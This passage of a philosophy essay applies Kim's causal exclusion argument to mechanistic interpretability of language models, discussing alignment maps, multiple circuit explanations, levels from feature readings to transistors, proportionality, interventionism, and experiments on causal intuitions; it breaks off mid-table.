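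The maps had limits. One candidate algorithm for the pairs task stores a copy of the first object and does everything else in one step. The non-linear map's accuracy on it stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the map exceeded 99 percent accuracy on them, so it could memorize a small set but not learn a general rule. Similarly, when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the map failed on the random Pythia model but still worked perfectly on the trained one.

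### Which maps leave the claim with content

If every map is allowed, too many high-level states have realizers. The same layer would realize both a Texas state and an area-code state, and copying either would change the answer in the right way. On Kim's preferred view, each state would be identical to its realizer, so there would be as much reason to call the area-code state a cause of "Austin" as to call the Texas state one.

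Allowing only rotations restores the possibility of failing the test. It also suits the symmetry of the residual stream. If the rotation W finds the Texas variable in one model, then WRᵀ finds it in the copy whose stream has been turned by R, by the same cancellation as before. WRᵀ is also a rotation, so the two models always get the same result. A test restricted to single coordinates can succeed on a model and fail on its rotated copy.

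Allowing only rotations treats every set of perpendicular axes alike, but it still privileges the structure of a vector space, in which states add up and features lie in flat subspaces. Suppose a copy of a network stores the cube of each stream coordinate and takes the cube root before every use. The copy computes the same function as the original, but a variable that lies along a straight line in the original could lie along a curve in the copy, where a rotation might not find it.

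One reason to privilege the vector space is that transformers read the stream through dot products and write to it by addition. The network of cubes would need a different way of adding, so it would not be an ordinary transformer. This is a good reason to expect many variables to be linear, but it doesn't show that all of them are. A layer's neurons can respond to a curved pattern in the stream, and researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some features need several dimensions. Geiger and colleagues prefer to leave linearity out of the theory and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

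Sutter and colleagues tested matching methods on small networks trained to use a known formula, either "(p and q) or (q and r)" or the equivalent "q and (p or r)". When a network had learned the first formula, rotations matched it perfectly but matched the second only about 75 percent of the time. When a network had learned the second, rotations matched the first about 65 percent of the time. Non-linear maps matched both formulas almost perfectly in both networks, so they could not identify the one in use. This supports allowing only linear maps, but the training had forced the variables into particular neurons, which made them easy for a linear map to find.

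Linear maps were sometimes more accurate on the task than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of it. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that their results favour linear maps, but say they can't turn it into an argument. The same difficulty arose in an earlier debate about probes, where a powerful probe may memorize the task, a weak one may miss what the network represents, and nobody found an agreed way to balance the two risks.

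### Several explanations of one network

Even without rotation, more than one map can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, exhaustively searched small networks, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

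They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms, one that combines "A or B" with "not both" and one that combines "A but not B" with "B but not A". Both passed the interchange test with perfect accuracy, and there were 159 ways of matching them to groups of neurons. Allowing rotations could increase that number but not reduce it, since leaving the axes alone is a special case of rotating them.

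The result held in other networks too. As Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. Under 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Networks this small offer few ways to rule out an explanation. XOR has only four input combinations apart from noise, while a language model has to respond to an enormous range of prompts. Consistent with this, networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

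The interchange test may therefore not settle what P is in the exclusion argument. If two groups of neurons pass the test equally well as candidates for the Texas variable, it gives no reason to identify the Texas state with one rather than the other. In some cases the groups may be successive stages of one process or redundant copies, and then both can be realizers. In others, the candidate matches assign different intermediate steps to the same neurons, and which step took place remains open.

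### Implementation, representation and new inputs

Philosophers have faced a similar problem since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on simple accounts, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. A common reply, associated with David Chalmers, is that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Sutter and colleagues' maps meet this condition and still make implementation trivial.

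Geiger, Harding and Icard accept much of this conclusion. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of admissible maps if some map in the class translates the network into a form that the algorithm abstracts. They are willing to allow any class, because an experimenter can use even a contrived map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

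Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the pairs task that stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but not whether the second pair matches. That missing fact follows from the other two, so under a suitable map the circuit implements the two-step algorithm. But to set "the first pair matches" to false under this map, the experimenter must also change how the circuit computes its stored answer. Most people would hesitate to call this the two-step algorithm.

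A representation must also carry information about something, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. The Texas reading plausibly meets all three conditions. It is high when a text is about Texas, the model uses it to reach "Austin", and it could be wrong if a prompt is about Dallas, Georgia, and the model still treats the state as Texas.

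Error is the hardest condition to meet when maps are unrestricted. For any mistake a network makes, there is a more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake as a rule, and the network implements that algorithm perfectly. To call the Georgia case an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, in which the variable stands for the state that contains the city, even though it fits the network's behaviour slightly less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simpler algorithms may predict more, or that the system itself may treat some outputs as errors and tend to correct them.

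Their main criterion for a good explanation is whether it extends to new inputs. Researchers see only a sample of what a model does and want to predict the rest. Earlier work that used linear maps to locate variables helped predict how models would handle variations on a task, such as a question about prices asked in a different currency. A map that only fits the training examples is unlikely to help with such predictions, as the experiment with new names showed.

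Requiring maps to generalize justifies limiting which maps we allow, but it doesn't justify allowing only linear ones. In the test with new names, the non-linear map worked perfectly on the trained Pythia model and the linear map only fairly well. If a non-linear map keeps working on new inputs and a linear map doesn't, we have more reason to think the non-linear one identifies a realizer. The criterion also depends on which inputs we care about, so someone could object that it makes the Texas state's realizer depend on our interests. Our interests do determine which questions we test, but not the results. If we fit a map on questions about capitals and then use it to swap Texas for California in a question about the largest city, whether the model answers "Los Angeles" depends on the network.

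## Whether the exclusion argument keeps its form from level to level

An alignment map ties the Texas state to one low-level description, but most such descriptions have a still lower one beneath them. The Texas reading depends on a vector, a chip holds the vector as a list of rounded numbers, arithmetic acts on those numbers, and transistors carry out the arithmetic. Kim's argument could apply at each of these steps, with the higher item as M and the lower one as P. Whether it does depends on the relation between the two items, which is not the same at every step.

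### The steps from the reading to the transistors

The Texas reading and the vector are both properties of the residual stream at one position and layer. The stream has the vector (3, 4) and therefore a Texas reading of 5, just as a scarlet ball is therefore red. Other vectors have the same reading, so the relation is many-to-one. Writing the vector as a list of coordinates only redescribes it.

The additions that produce the vector after layer 10 are over by the time the vector exists, so they are earlier causes of it and not its realizer, and the ban on overdetermination doesn't apply to them. Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, notes that Kim allowed an event to have two sufficient causes if they are links in one chain, as when somebody throws a brick and it breaks a window.

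The stored numbers that exist at the same time as the vector match it only approximately. In bfloat16, the numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so a chip stores both 5 and 5.01 as 5. Two exact vectors can therefore differ while their stored numbers are the same, which means the exact vector does not supervene on the stored numbers. The supervenience premise is true only if "the vector" means the rounded one.

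An addition, in turn, consists of many transistors switching over a few billionths of a second. The circuit lines up the exponents of the two numbers, adds the fractions and rounds the result, using different transistors for each step. The addition and the switching take up the same interval, and neither is complete at any one instant.

The table tests Kim's premises at each step. The closure column concerns the level of the lower item.

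| Step | Supervenience | Distinctness | Closure | No overdetermination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading to vector | True, given the weights | True, as many vectors share a reading | True in exact arithmetic, counting the vectors at all positions | Disputed, as the vector guarantees the reading | The argument runs |
| Vector to coordinate list | True in both directions | False | Same as for the vector | Nothing to test, as there is only one cause | Nothing to exclude |
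| Vector to arithmetic | True of the rounded vector only | True, as storage formats and orders of addition vary | Approximate, as other users' requests can affect the last digits | Disputed for the stored numbers, irrelevant to earlier operations | The argument runs approximately |
| Arithmetic to transistors | True, given the program | True of kinds of operation, disputed for a single operation | Nearly true | Disputed, as the switching guarantees the operation | The argument runs unless each operation is identical with its switching |

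Kim tries to settle the dispute over the fourth premise with a thought experiment. Suppose M and P are both sufficient causes of P*. Kim argues that in a world without P, but otherwise as similar to ours as possible, M would cause P* by itself and closure would fail. Block answers that the nearest world without P may simply contain another realizer. Cain would still have strangled Abel if both men had been made of different molecules after ten years of eating different molecules of the same foods. This sort of replacement is routine on a chip. If the software had put the activations in other memory cells, the model would still have reached a Texas state and answered "Austin", and every physical event would still have had a physical cause.

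Holubenko (2024), in *The Causal Exclusion Argument and its Critique in Debates on Reductionism*, defends Kim on this point. The paper argues that it doesn't matter which realizer we remove, because we could remove them all, and if M cannot occur without some physical base, it has no causal independence. The Texas state does need some realizer, but this proves little because both sides accept it. They disagree about whether the state causes anything when it has one.

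### Whether causal work drains to the bottom

Since nothing in the exclusion argument is specific to minds, the P of one step can be the M of the next. If the vector excludes the reading as a cause, then the arithmetic excludes the vector, the transistors exclude the arithmetic, and the electrons and nuclei in the silicon exclude the transistors. This is causal drainage. *Comments on Patrick McGivern's "Parts of Properties"* (Alward 2004) gives a compact version. If no large-scale property is reducible to the small-scale properties on which it supervenes, and the small-scale properties always exclude the large-scale ones as causes, then either reality has a bottom level or no property causes anything.

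If causal work does drain away, the exclusion argument rules out neurons, feature directions and transistors as causes of "Austin". Researchers could still ask whether neurons or feature directions give the better description for predicting or controlling the model, but not which of the two causes "Austin".

Block thinks causal drainage shows that exclusion is false, and his strongest argument concerns a world with no bottom level. Many physicists expected the Standard Model to be replaced, and the Nobel laureate Hans Dehmelt had suggested that particles might have parts without end. If there were no bottom level and exclusion held, every level would lose its causal powers to the one below, and nothing would cause anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues that, since physics has not settled whether there is a bottom level, it is an open question whether cancer ever causes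 death. The lawyer is plainly wrong, so Block concludes that the exclusion argument must be wrong too.

The same reasoning applies to a network. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, and Claude answered "Sacramento". It would be strange if electrons had to have no parts for the replacement to cause the new answer.

One could object that losing causation at each of infinitely many levels doesn't add up to no causation at all. Block replies that the lawyer would then have two open questions to cite, one in physics and one in logic, and would still be wrong. A more serious limitation is that an absurd conclusion shows that some part of the argument is false, but not which part. Other critics had argued that biology obviously involves causes, so any argument against them must fail. According to Baltimore's *Type Physicalism and Causal Exclusion* (2013),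 Kim answered that being sure a property has effects doesn't explain how it can have them, given the rest of what one believes. Block blames the exclusion principle, whereas Kim denies that the argument applies at every step, and where it does apply he would give up distinctness.

### Levels and orders

Kim discussed drainage in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), the book that Block criticizes. He replied to Block in *Blocking causal drainage and other maintenance chores with mental causation* (2003), published in the same journal issue as Block's criticism, and returned to the subject in his 2005 book.

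Kim's 1998 answer depends on the meaning of "level". He assigns a property to the level of the object that has it, so Socrates' properties are on a higher level than those of his cells. Supervenience, in his view, connects properties of the same object, as when Socrates' goodness supervenes on his honesty, generosity, courage and wisdom. Such properties differ in order but not in level. Exclusion therefore applies only between orders, and causal work cannot drain from Socrates into his cells.

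In a network, the argument therefore still applies to the step from the vector to the reading, which matters most to researchers who study features. The reading and the vector are properties of one object, so they compete, and the vector excludes the reading unless the two are identical. Alward points out that drainage within a level is harmless as long as the level has a lowest order. Here the vector is the lowest order, because every reading is a function of it. A transistor is a different object from the stream, so on Kim's account it doesn't compete with the vector.

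Block replies that the exclusion argument doesn't depend on this sense of "level". Socrates also has neurological, biochemical and atomic properties, so causal powers could drain through all of these without leaving Socrates. Likewise, a single chip has the properties of holding a Texas state, carrying out certain additions, and containing transistors in certain states. Kim conceded that the problem of exclusion within a level remained.

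Baltimore argues that M and P don't need to belong to the same object. He replaces supervenience with a relation he calls inter-level dependence: whenever a higher-level property is present, some set of lower-level physical properties is present at the same time and guarantees it. Every step of Kim's argument still works. Baltimore quotes examples from Thomas Bontly which show that competing causes can belong to different objects. A cancer might be due to nicotine in cigarettes or asbestos in the air, and a crash to a drunk driver or an icy road. But nicotine and asbestos are independent of each other, so the examples don't show that a chip competes with its own transistors.

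### Configurations of parts

Kim's other answer is that some high-level properties are identical with arrangements of parts. He calls a property micro-based if having it consists in being made up of non-overlapping parts a₁ to aₙ, each with a certain property, that stand in a certain relation R:

P₁(a₁), …, Pₙ(aₙ) and R(a₁, …, aₙ).

Being a water molecule is a micro-based property, because it consists in having two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom bonded in a particular way. The property belongs to the whole molecule and can give it causal powers that no single atom has.

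A logic gate on a chip is a similar case. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, and it usually consists of four transistors. Two in series connect the output to ground, and two in parallel connect it to the power supply. Each transistor only passes or blocks current, so only the whole gate computes NAND. The gate is just those four transistors wired this way, so it has no separate causal role for the exclusion argument to eliminate.

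*Kim's toppling house of cards* discusses the philosopher Paul Noordhof's objection that the powers of the parts would pre-empt those of the gate, just as a base property pre-empts a supervenient one. Baltimore uses a related point of Bontly's. If two properties are identical, anything that has one has the other. The gate has the property of consisting of four transistors and no transistor does, so that property is not identical with any property of a transistor.

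Kim identifies the gate's property with the whole configuration of transistors, not with a property of any one transistor. "This gate consists of four transistors wired in this way" and "these four transistors are wired in this way" seem to state the same fact with different grammatical subjects, like "the couple is married" and "they are married to each other". If there is only one fact, there is no separate gate-level cause for the transistors to pre-empt.

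### One property with several compositions

Block's main objection to the identity answer is that one property can have several compositions. Some jade is nephrite, a calcium magnesium silicate, and some is jadeite, a sodium aluminium silicate. Alward explains that this blocks the identity because if being jade were identical with both being nephrite and being jadeite, those two properties would be identical, and they aren't.

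Kim usually responds by splitting the property in two. On this view, two properties share the name "jade", and no single property of being jade has causal powers. He reasons similarly about pain. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, that is because of how human brains are wired, and we shouldn't expect the same of Martians with different wiring.

Block replies that some properties obey the same law in things with very different compositions. Diamond is crystalline and glass is not, but rigid bodies of either material obey the same laws of motion. Their molecular structure matters when they stop being rigid, because they deform and break differently. Block thinks Kim needs to give a reason for denying that rigidity itself has effects.

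In the network, identity stops causal power from draining to lower levels only for particular circuits. One NAND gate on one chip is identical with its four transistors, but NAND gates in general are not, since older chips built them from two switching transistors and a component that acts as a resistor. Addition has even more compositions, because Llama models run on both laptop processors and GPUs, whose circuits differ. The higher-level kinds that researchers talk about, such as a vector or a Texas reading, also have no single composition they could be identical with.

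One vector can be computed in many ways, but this revives the worry that causal powers drain down to lower levels less than one might expect. If two servers add the same terms in different orders and get the same rounded numbers, they have reached the same state by different routes. Later layers receive only the numbers, so the effects are the same as long as the servers process them in the same way from then on. Kim's reason for splitting pain into separate kinds was that different wiring may mean different laws, and that reason doesn't apply here because the law is the same.

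If the two orders give different last digits, the servers hold slightly different vectors. A looser kind, such as "any vector within 0.001 of this one", includes both vectors, but it has several compositions, so the drainage problem returns for that kind. The Texas state belongs to such a kind, because tiny differences in the reading rarely change the answer.

Storage is a clearer case of multiple composition, because rotated or compressed copies of a model store different numbers. As with glass and diamond, the differences show mainly when something fails, such as a memory cell.

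Kim could still claim identity for each run separately. On that view, the Texas state in a given run is the vector, the vector is the charge in certain memory cells, and so on to lower levels, so the Texas state causes whatever the charges cause. The Texas state then keeps its causal powers, but it is no longer a single kind of cause that recurs across prompts. Even on a single chip, splitting the property by vector would give a different Texas property for almost every prompt, which would make it hard to explain why a direction fitted on some prompts can work on others.

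Holubenko would reject this way of posing the problem. In his view, there is one causal reality that can be described in several ways, and Block treats the descriptions as layers of the world. That is right about coordinate lists, but it fits the reading less well, since nobody can recover the vector from the reading. A reading of 5 contains less information than the vector, and many other runs give the same reading.

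### One form, several forms or none

Baltimore's view implies that the exclusion argument has the same form at every level, though the realizer can differ. The argument needs only a lower-level state P that is distinct from the higher-level state, present at the same time and sufficient for it, so P can be a vector, an arithmetic operation or a set of transistors. This also weakens Kim's preferred solution of identifying mental states with brain states because, Baltimore argues, the exclusion argument applies to brain states too. Only identity with properties of fundamental particles would protect a mental state, and he thinks physicalism rules that out. Likewise, identifying the Texas state with a vector protects it from exclusion only to the extent that the vector is protected.

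Alternatively, the argument may take several forms. Kim and Alward partly support this view, since they treat competition between two orders of property differently from the relation between a whole and its parts. In *Does the supervenience argument generalize?*, Bliss and Fernandez distinguish three readings of the claim that the argument extends to all the sciences, and think the claim is plausible on some and implausible on others.

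Corry also distinguishes the version of the argument that needs causal closure from the one that doesn't, which he calls the Direct Argument. The version that needs closure does not apply where the lower level is not causally closed.

Earley's *How Philosophy of Mind Needs Philosophy of Chemistry* quotes a 2005 passage in which Kim argues that the mental will not collapse into the biological, because the biological is not causally closed and only fundamental microphysics is likely to be. By the same reasoning, neurons and vectors cannot exclude the Texas state, because they are not causally closed either: other requests on the server and memory faults also affect activations. The exclusion argument would skip these levels and set the Texas state directly against the physics of the chip.

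Earley takes Kim to mean that every event with a cause is caused only at the level of elementary particles. But Kim added a footnote about the best-developed scheme of levels, by Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam, in which the bottom level includes everything made of particles. Under that scheme, a whole chip and its gates would belong to the causally closed domain.

Others think the argument fails, though they disagree about where. Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, objects to the first half, where Kim treats M and P* as rival explanations of M*. He argues that P* guarantees M* but does not cause it, so M* does not have two rival causes, and M could cause M* without causing P*. This would let each level keep its own causal relations. But it does little for the Texas state, because the effects researchers measure are changes in the output scores, and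 those scores are P*. Campbell accepts that his reply is no defence for those who already believe mental states have physical effects.

Corry argues that the Direct Argument fails on any account of causation. If to cause something is just to be sufficient for it, then P causes M as well as P*, so P, M and P* form a chain, and Kim allows two sufficient causes in a chain. Kim could add that causes must come before their effects, which would stop P from causing M. But even with that condition, sufficiency gives no reason to accept the exclusion principle. Corry's example is of causes on which an effect depends. A match would not have lit if nobody had struck it, nor if the air had contained no oxygen, and neither fact excludes the other. A stronger notion of causation might support the exclusion principle, but then P's guaranteeing M would no longer show that P causes P*.

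If Corry is right, the only version of the exclusion argument left is the one that needs closure. He thinks this version begs the question against emergentists, who believe that high-level properties have effects beyond those of the physical properties beneath them. His objection is weak for a chip, because engineers can explain its switching by ordinary electronics. The closure version could therefore still exclude the Texas state as a cause, but only in favour of causes at the level of transistors or below, where closure is at least nearly true.

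Block rejects the exclusion principle itself, and Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, looks for a principled reason to do the same. Weslake states the principle as a claim about explanation, that if an event has a complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties, it has none in terms of any other. The Texas state makes this easy to doubt. A full record of the chip's switching would explain the answer "Austin", but it could still be true that the model gave that answer because it had represented Texas. Rejecting the principle takes a reason beyond this doubt. One proposed reason is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to produce it but no more specific.

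## Choosing the cause by what makes a difference

Stephen Yablo proposed this requirement, which he called proportionality, in 1992. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a crimson tile. Yablo concludes that the tile's redness is the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet tile, so crimson is more specific than the effect needs. By the exclusion principle, the crimson colour should be the cause and the redness should do nothing, because being crimson guarantees being red, just as P guarantees M, and is enough to make the pigeon peck.

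Yablo's test compares what would have happened under different conditions. We can use it without first deciding which level is the real one, so it applies to coordinates, vectors and readings.

### Coordinates and readings under the same test

Take the state (3, 4) again, and suppose the later layers answer "Austin" when the reading along (0.6, 0.8) exceeds 4 and something else otherwise. The reading is 5, so the model answers "Austin". The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes one coordinate in the original model or in its rotated copy, whose state is (5, 0).

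| Model | Change | New state | Reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First coordinate to 0 | (0, 4) | 3.2 | Different |
| Original | Second coordinate to 0 | (3, 0) | 1.8 | Different |
| Rotated copy | First coordinate to 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | Different |
| Rotated copy | Second coordinate to 10 | (5, 10) | 5 | "Austin" |

In the rotated copy, changing the second coordinate never affects the answer, because the feature's direction there is (1, 0). The two models compute the same function, so the choice of basis determines whether coordinate 2 matters but not whether the reading matters.

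Changing "coordinate 2" moves the vector in a different direction in each model. Setting the original second coordinate to 0 moves the vector from (3, 4) to (3, 0). In the rotated axes, the same move goes from (5, 0) to (1.8, −2.4), which changes both coordinates. Saying that a coordinate matters means that the answer responds to movement in one particular direction while the other coordinate stays fixed.

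### Exclusion in the opposite direction

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turned Yablo's idea into a definition with two conditions. F makes a difference to G when

1. G is present in every relevantly similar situation in which F is present, and
2. G is absent in every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent.

They illustrate it with a drug that cures patients only at doses of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. The cause is "a dose of at least 150 mg", because only that meets both conditions. "A dose above 50 mg" is too broad, since 100 mg would have failed, and "a dose of exactly 150 mg" is too narrow, since 200 mg would also have worked.

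The answer "Austin" has a threshold of the same kind.

| Candidate cause | Always gives "Austin"? | Is "Austin" always absent without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading above 1 | No, a reading of 2 gives another answer | Yes |
| Reading above 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Reading of exactly 5 | Yes | No, a reading of 6 also gives "Austin" |
| State of exactly (3, 4) | Yes | No, (4, 3) has a reading of 4.8 |

Let M be "the reading exceeds 4" and N be "the state is exactly (3, 4)". If the state had been (4, 3), the model would still have answered "Austin", so N fails the second condition, while M meets both. M therefore excludes its realizer N as a cause of the answer, which List and Menzies call downward exclusion. Kim's principle would instead make N the cause, because N realizes M and is enough for the answer.

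The result holds only if at least one of the nearest alternatives to N still realizes M and still leads to the answer. List and Menzies call the relation between M and its effect realization-insensitive in that case. They prove that if M is a difference-maker, exclusion runs downward if and only if the relation is realization-insensitive. In the example, the feature's direction has length one, so moving the state by some distance changes the reading by at most that distance. The reading is 1 above the threshold, so every state less than 1 away from (3, 4) still gives "Austin".

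Corry points out that Kim set this possibility aside by assuming that no other physical base for M would have been available on the occasion. That assumption is hard to defend for a language model, since slightly rewording the question would change the vector but probably leave the Texas reading high.

The hardware-level candidates fail the test. The exact voltages are too specific, and a bare list of floating-point operations is not specific enough, because it can be the same for Dallas and Cleveland.

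Sometimes the lower-level state is the cause and excludes the higher-level one. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, crimson would be the cause and red would not. Likewise, if the effect is the exact list of output scores instead of the word "Austin", then "reading above 4" fails the first condition, since readings of 5 and 6 would usually give different scores, and the exact vector is a much better candidate. M and N can also both be causes, if every small change in the realizer would remove the effect. List and Menzies therefore treat the exclusion principle as an empirical claim that holds in some systems and fails in others.

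### Which alternatives count

Whether the exact vector makes a difference depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Suppose the only alternative to (3, 4) is a California state, (4, −3), with a Texas reading of 0. Then the answer changes whenever the state is not (3, 4), so the exact vector and the reading both make a difference. An experimenter who replaces the Texas state with the California state makes this comparison. One who adds a little random noise to the vector compares it with nearby vectors, and finds that the exact vector doesn't matter.

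List and Menzies accept that context determines which situations are similar enough to count, but they argue that people usually want causal claims to hold even if the circumstances change slightly. A point-blank shot would still kill if the circumstances were slightly different. In an example from David Lewis, a letter of recommendation leads through a long series of accidents to the birth, and so eventually to the death, of a stranger's descendant. Few people would say that the letter caused the death, since a small change could have broken the chain. List and Menzies add that in the sciences of high-level things, a causal claim should usually also hold under changes of realizer.

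This comparison doesn't guarantee a result in favour of the high level, though one could object that it was chosen to do so. If small changes to the vector had changed the answer, the same comparison would have counted against the reading.

Dependence on alternatives is also not limited to high-level causes. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, gives the example of a house fire that starts with a short circuit. Normally the short circuit is the cause and oxygen is background. In a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen, where short circuits happen all the time, oxygen would be the cause of a fire.

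Russo (2013), in *A Defense of Nonreductive Mental Causation*, objects that proportionality, applied consistently, would rule out most of our ordinary causal judgments. The running example supports this. A question about Houston would also have led to "Austin", so by proportionality the mention of Dallas is too specific to be the cause, although it plainly had something to do with the answer. Russo drops proportionality but keeps the idea that causes make a difference. On this view, an earlier event causes a later one if the later one would not have happened without it, and a mental event and a neural event can both cause the same action. Russo accepts this overdetermination as harmless.

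A weaker use of proportionality avoids Russo's objection. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* distinguishes the claim that high-level causes are autonomous from the claim that they give better explanations. The second claim can be true even if the low-level cause is still a cause.

Backup causes, such as the direct route from Dallas to Austin, are a further difficulty, which List and Menzies leave aside. If that route had been enough to produce the answer by itself, removing the Texas state would not have changed the answer, and that state would have failed the second condition. The swap with California did change the answer, so the Texas state made a difference at least in that comparison.

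### Intervening on a state that has a realizer

Among difference-making theories of causation, James Woodward's interventionist theory is closest to what researchers do with networks. Roughly, C causes E if and only if an intervention on C would change E. Raatikainen notes that the intervention must be possible in principle, though it need not be practical. Helen Beebee is fairly confident that some defence of high-level causes succeeds, and thinks Woodward's is the most likely to.

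An intervention on C is a fair test of whether C causes E only if it affects E through C alone. If the patients who take a drug also get more rest, the trial cannot show that the drug cured them. Michael Baumgartner used this requirement to argue against high-level causes without relying on causal closure. Nobody can change the Texas reading without changing the vector, and the vector affects the answer too. If the vector is a separate cause, every intervention on the reading fails this requirement, so the reading causes nothing.

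Weslake answers it by restricting which variables can count as rivals. Two variables belong in the same causal model only if an experimenter could set each of them independently of the other. Rest and medicine meet this condition, but the reading and the vector don't, because fixing the vector fixes the reading. A test of the reading therefore doesn't have to hold the vector constant. Without this restriction, a variable defined as twice the reading would also count as a rival. Anyone can define such a variable for anything, so no variable would cause anything. Scientists also don't usually hold a variable's realizers constant when they test its effects.

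An experimenter can change the reading in more than one way. Setting the second coordinate to 0 lowers it to 1.8, and so does moving the state directly along the feature's direction to (1.08, 1.44). Both changes have the same effect on the answer in the example, but in a real model they would have different side effects on other features. Woodward has proposed that a high-level cause should have the same effect however an experimenter changes it, which researchers can test by changing it in several ways. Weslake doubts that every cause meets this condition. Air causes a match to light, but adding air by adding oxygen has an effect that adding only nitrogen does not.

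The repaired theory also counts many variables as causes. In Weslake's formulation, one variable causes another if at least one suitable causal model represents it that way. Consider the second coordinate in the rotated axes, which measures the state along (−0.8, 0.6). It has no effect as long as the first rotated coordinate stays fixed. But an experimenter could pair it with the original first coordinate, since the two can be set independently. If the original first coordinate stays at 3 and the rotated second coordinate goes from 0 to −2.4, the state becomes (3, 0) and the answer changes. So even a direction that the model doesn't use would count as a cause. Requiring the axes to be perpendicular would prevent this, but the definition doesn't include that requirement.

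Weslake finds a similar weakness in cases where something outside the system helps determine the high-level state. The meaning of a pocket calculator's digits depends on the calculator's physical state and on how people interpret it. Changing the interpretation never changes the output. But if we hold the interpretation fixed, we can change the meaning only by changing the physical state, which can change the output. The theory requires only one model in which changing the meaning changes the output, so it counts the meaning as a cause of the output, which Weslake takes to be false. The theory gives a principled reason to reject exclusion, but it still has to explain why meanings are causes in minds and not in calculators.

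The Texas reading does not have this problem, because the vector and the direction determine its value. But the state is *about* Texas partly because of facts outside the vector, so its meaning is more like that of the calculator's digits. The theory gives more support to the claim that the reading causes "Austin" than to the claim that the model answers "Austin" because the state means Texas.

### Production and dependence

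Kim thought theories of this kind describe the wrong relation. An effect may depend on many things, but in his view a cause has to produce it, through a continuous physical process involving "energy flow and momentum transfer". He thought human agency requires causation in this sense, so showing that actions depend on mental states would not be enough to establish agency.

List and Menzies reply that Kim leaves production unexplained. If production means only that the cause reliably guarantees the effect, then a man who takes birth control pills produces his own failure to become pregnant. Raatikainen examines the most developed account of production, on which causal processes carry a conserved quantity such as energy or momentum. When a chalked cue strikes a ball, the ball receives both momentum and a spot of chalk, but only the momentum affects its path. The obvious explanation, that the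 ball would have moved the same way without the chalk, appeals to dependence.

Raatikainen also thinks that Kim's argument gets some of its force from an older view, which Kim had assumed in 1993, that a cause is a sufficient condition under a law. Sufficient conditions can contain irrelevant detail. If a poisoner puts a curse on a dose of cyanide, the cursed cyanide is sufficient for death, but the curse makes no difference.

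On the production view, where only energy flow counts, the cause is the electricity in the chip, not the vector, the neurons or the Texas reading. But this view doesn't fit transistors well either. When one input of a NAND gate is 0, the transistor it controls blocks the path to ground, and the output stays at 1. The output depends on the blocking transistor, although that transistor passes no energy to it. On a strict production view, many of the chip's transistors would therefore not be causes of what the chip does.

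Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's program model, from 1990, keeps more of Kim's view. They distinguish a property that produces an effect from one that programs for it, meaning that its presence ensures that some property that produces the effect is present. In one of their examples, a closed flask of boiling water cracks because one molecule strikes the glass hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature is causally relevant because it made it almost certain that some molecule would do this, even though the temperature didn't itself produce the crack. Similarly, a Texas reading above 4 ensures that the model is in one of the many vector states that lead to "Austin". Citing the reading is therefore informative, even for someone who believes that only the electricity produces anything. However, accepting the program model means conceding Kim's main conclusion, that the high-level state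 does not itself produce the effect.

### Experiments on what people find intuitive

Kim wrote that exclusion follows from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested whether ordinary people share that understanding in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*. They recruited participants online in the United States and asked about invented plants and rocks rather than minds, because people may not believe that mental states are physical.

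In one story, lizards that eat plants called yorgis develop arteritis, small tears in their arteries. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of heavy alpha-molecules, which tear the artery walls by bumping against them. Other participants read that some yorgis consist of alpha-molecules and some of pointed beta-molecules, which cause tears in a different way. A lizard then eats a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and gets arteritis. Did it get arteritis because the plant is a yorgi, or because the plant is made of alpha-molecules?

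In the first experiment, 68 people had to choose one answer. They favoured the molecules when yorgis came in only one kind, and were about evenly split when there were two. If exclusion were intuitive, they should have favoured the molecules when there were two kinds, because being a yorgi is then distinct from having either kind of molecule.

In the second experiment, 322 people could say that both answers were true. Blanchard and colleagues also varied the wording, asking what "made the difference to", "caused" or "physically produced" the effect. Most people accepted both answers under every wording, and asking what "physically produced" the effect did not make exclusion significantly more popular.

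In the third, with 218 people, arteritis could also take two forms, and participants judged both arteritis in general and the tiny holes that realized it in one lizard. The table gives the results, in percent, for the "caused" wording among participants who agreed that the plant or rock was nothing more than its parts.

| Experiment and effect | Kinds of realizer | Only the molecules or particles | Only being a yorgi or a rock of that kind | Both |
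|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, general effect | One | 19.4 | 0 | 80.6 |
| Second, general effect | Two | 10.0 | 20.0 | 70.0 |
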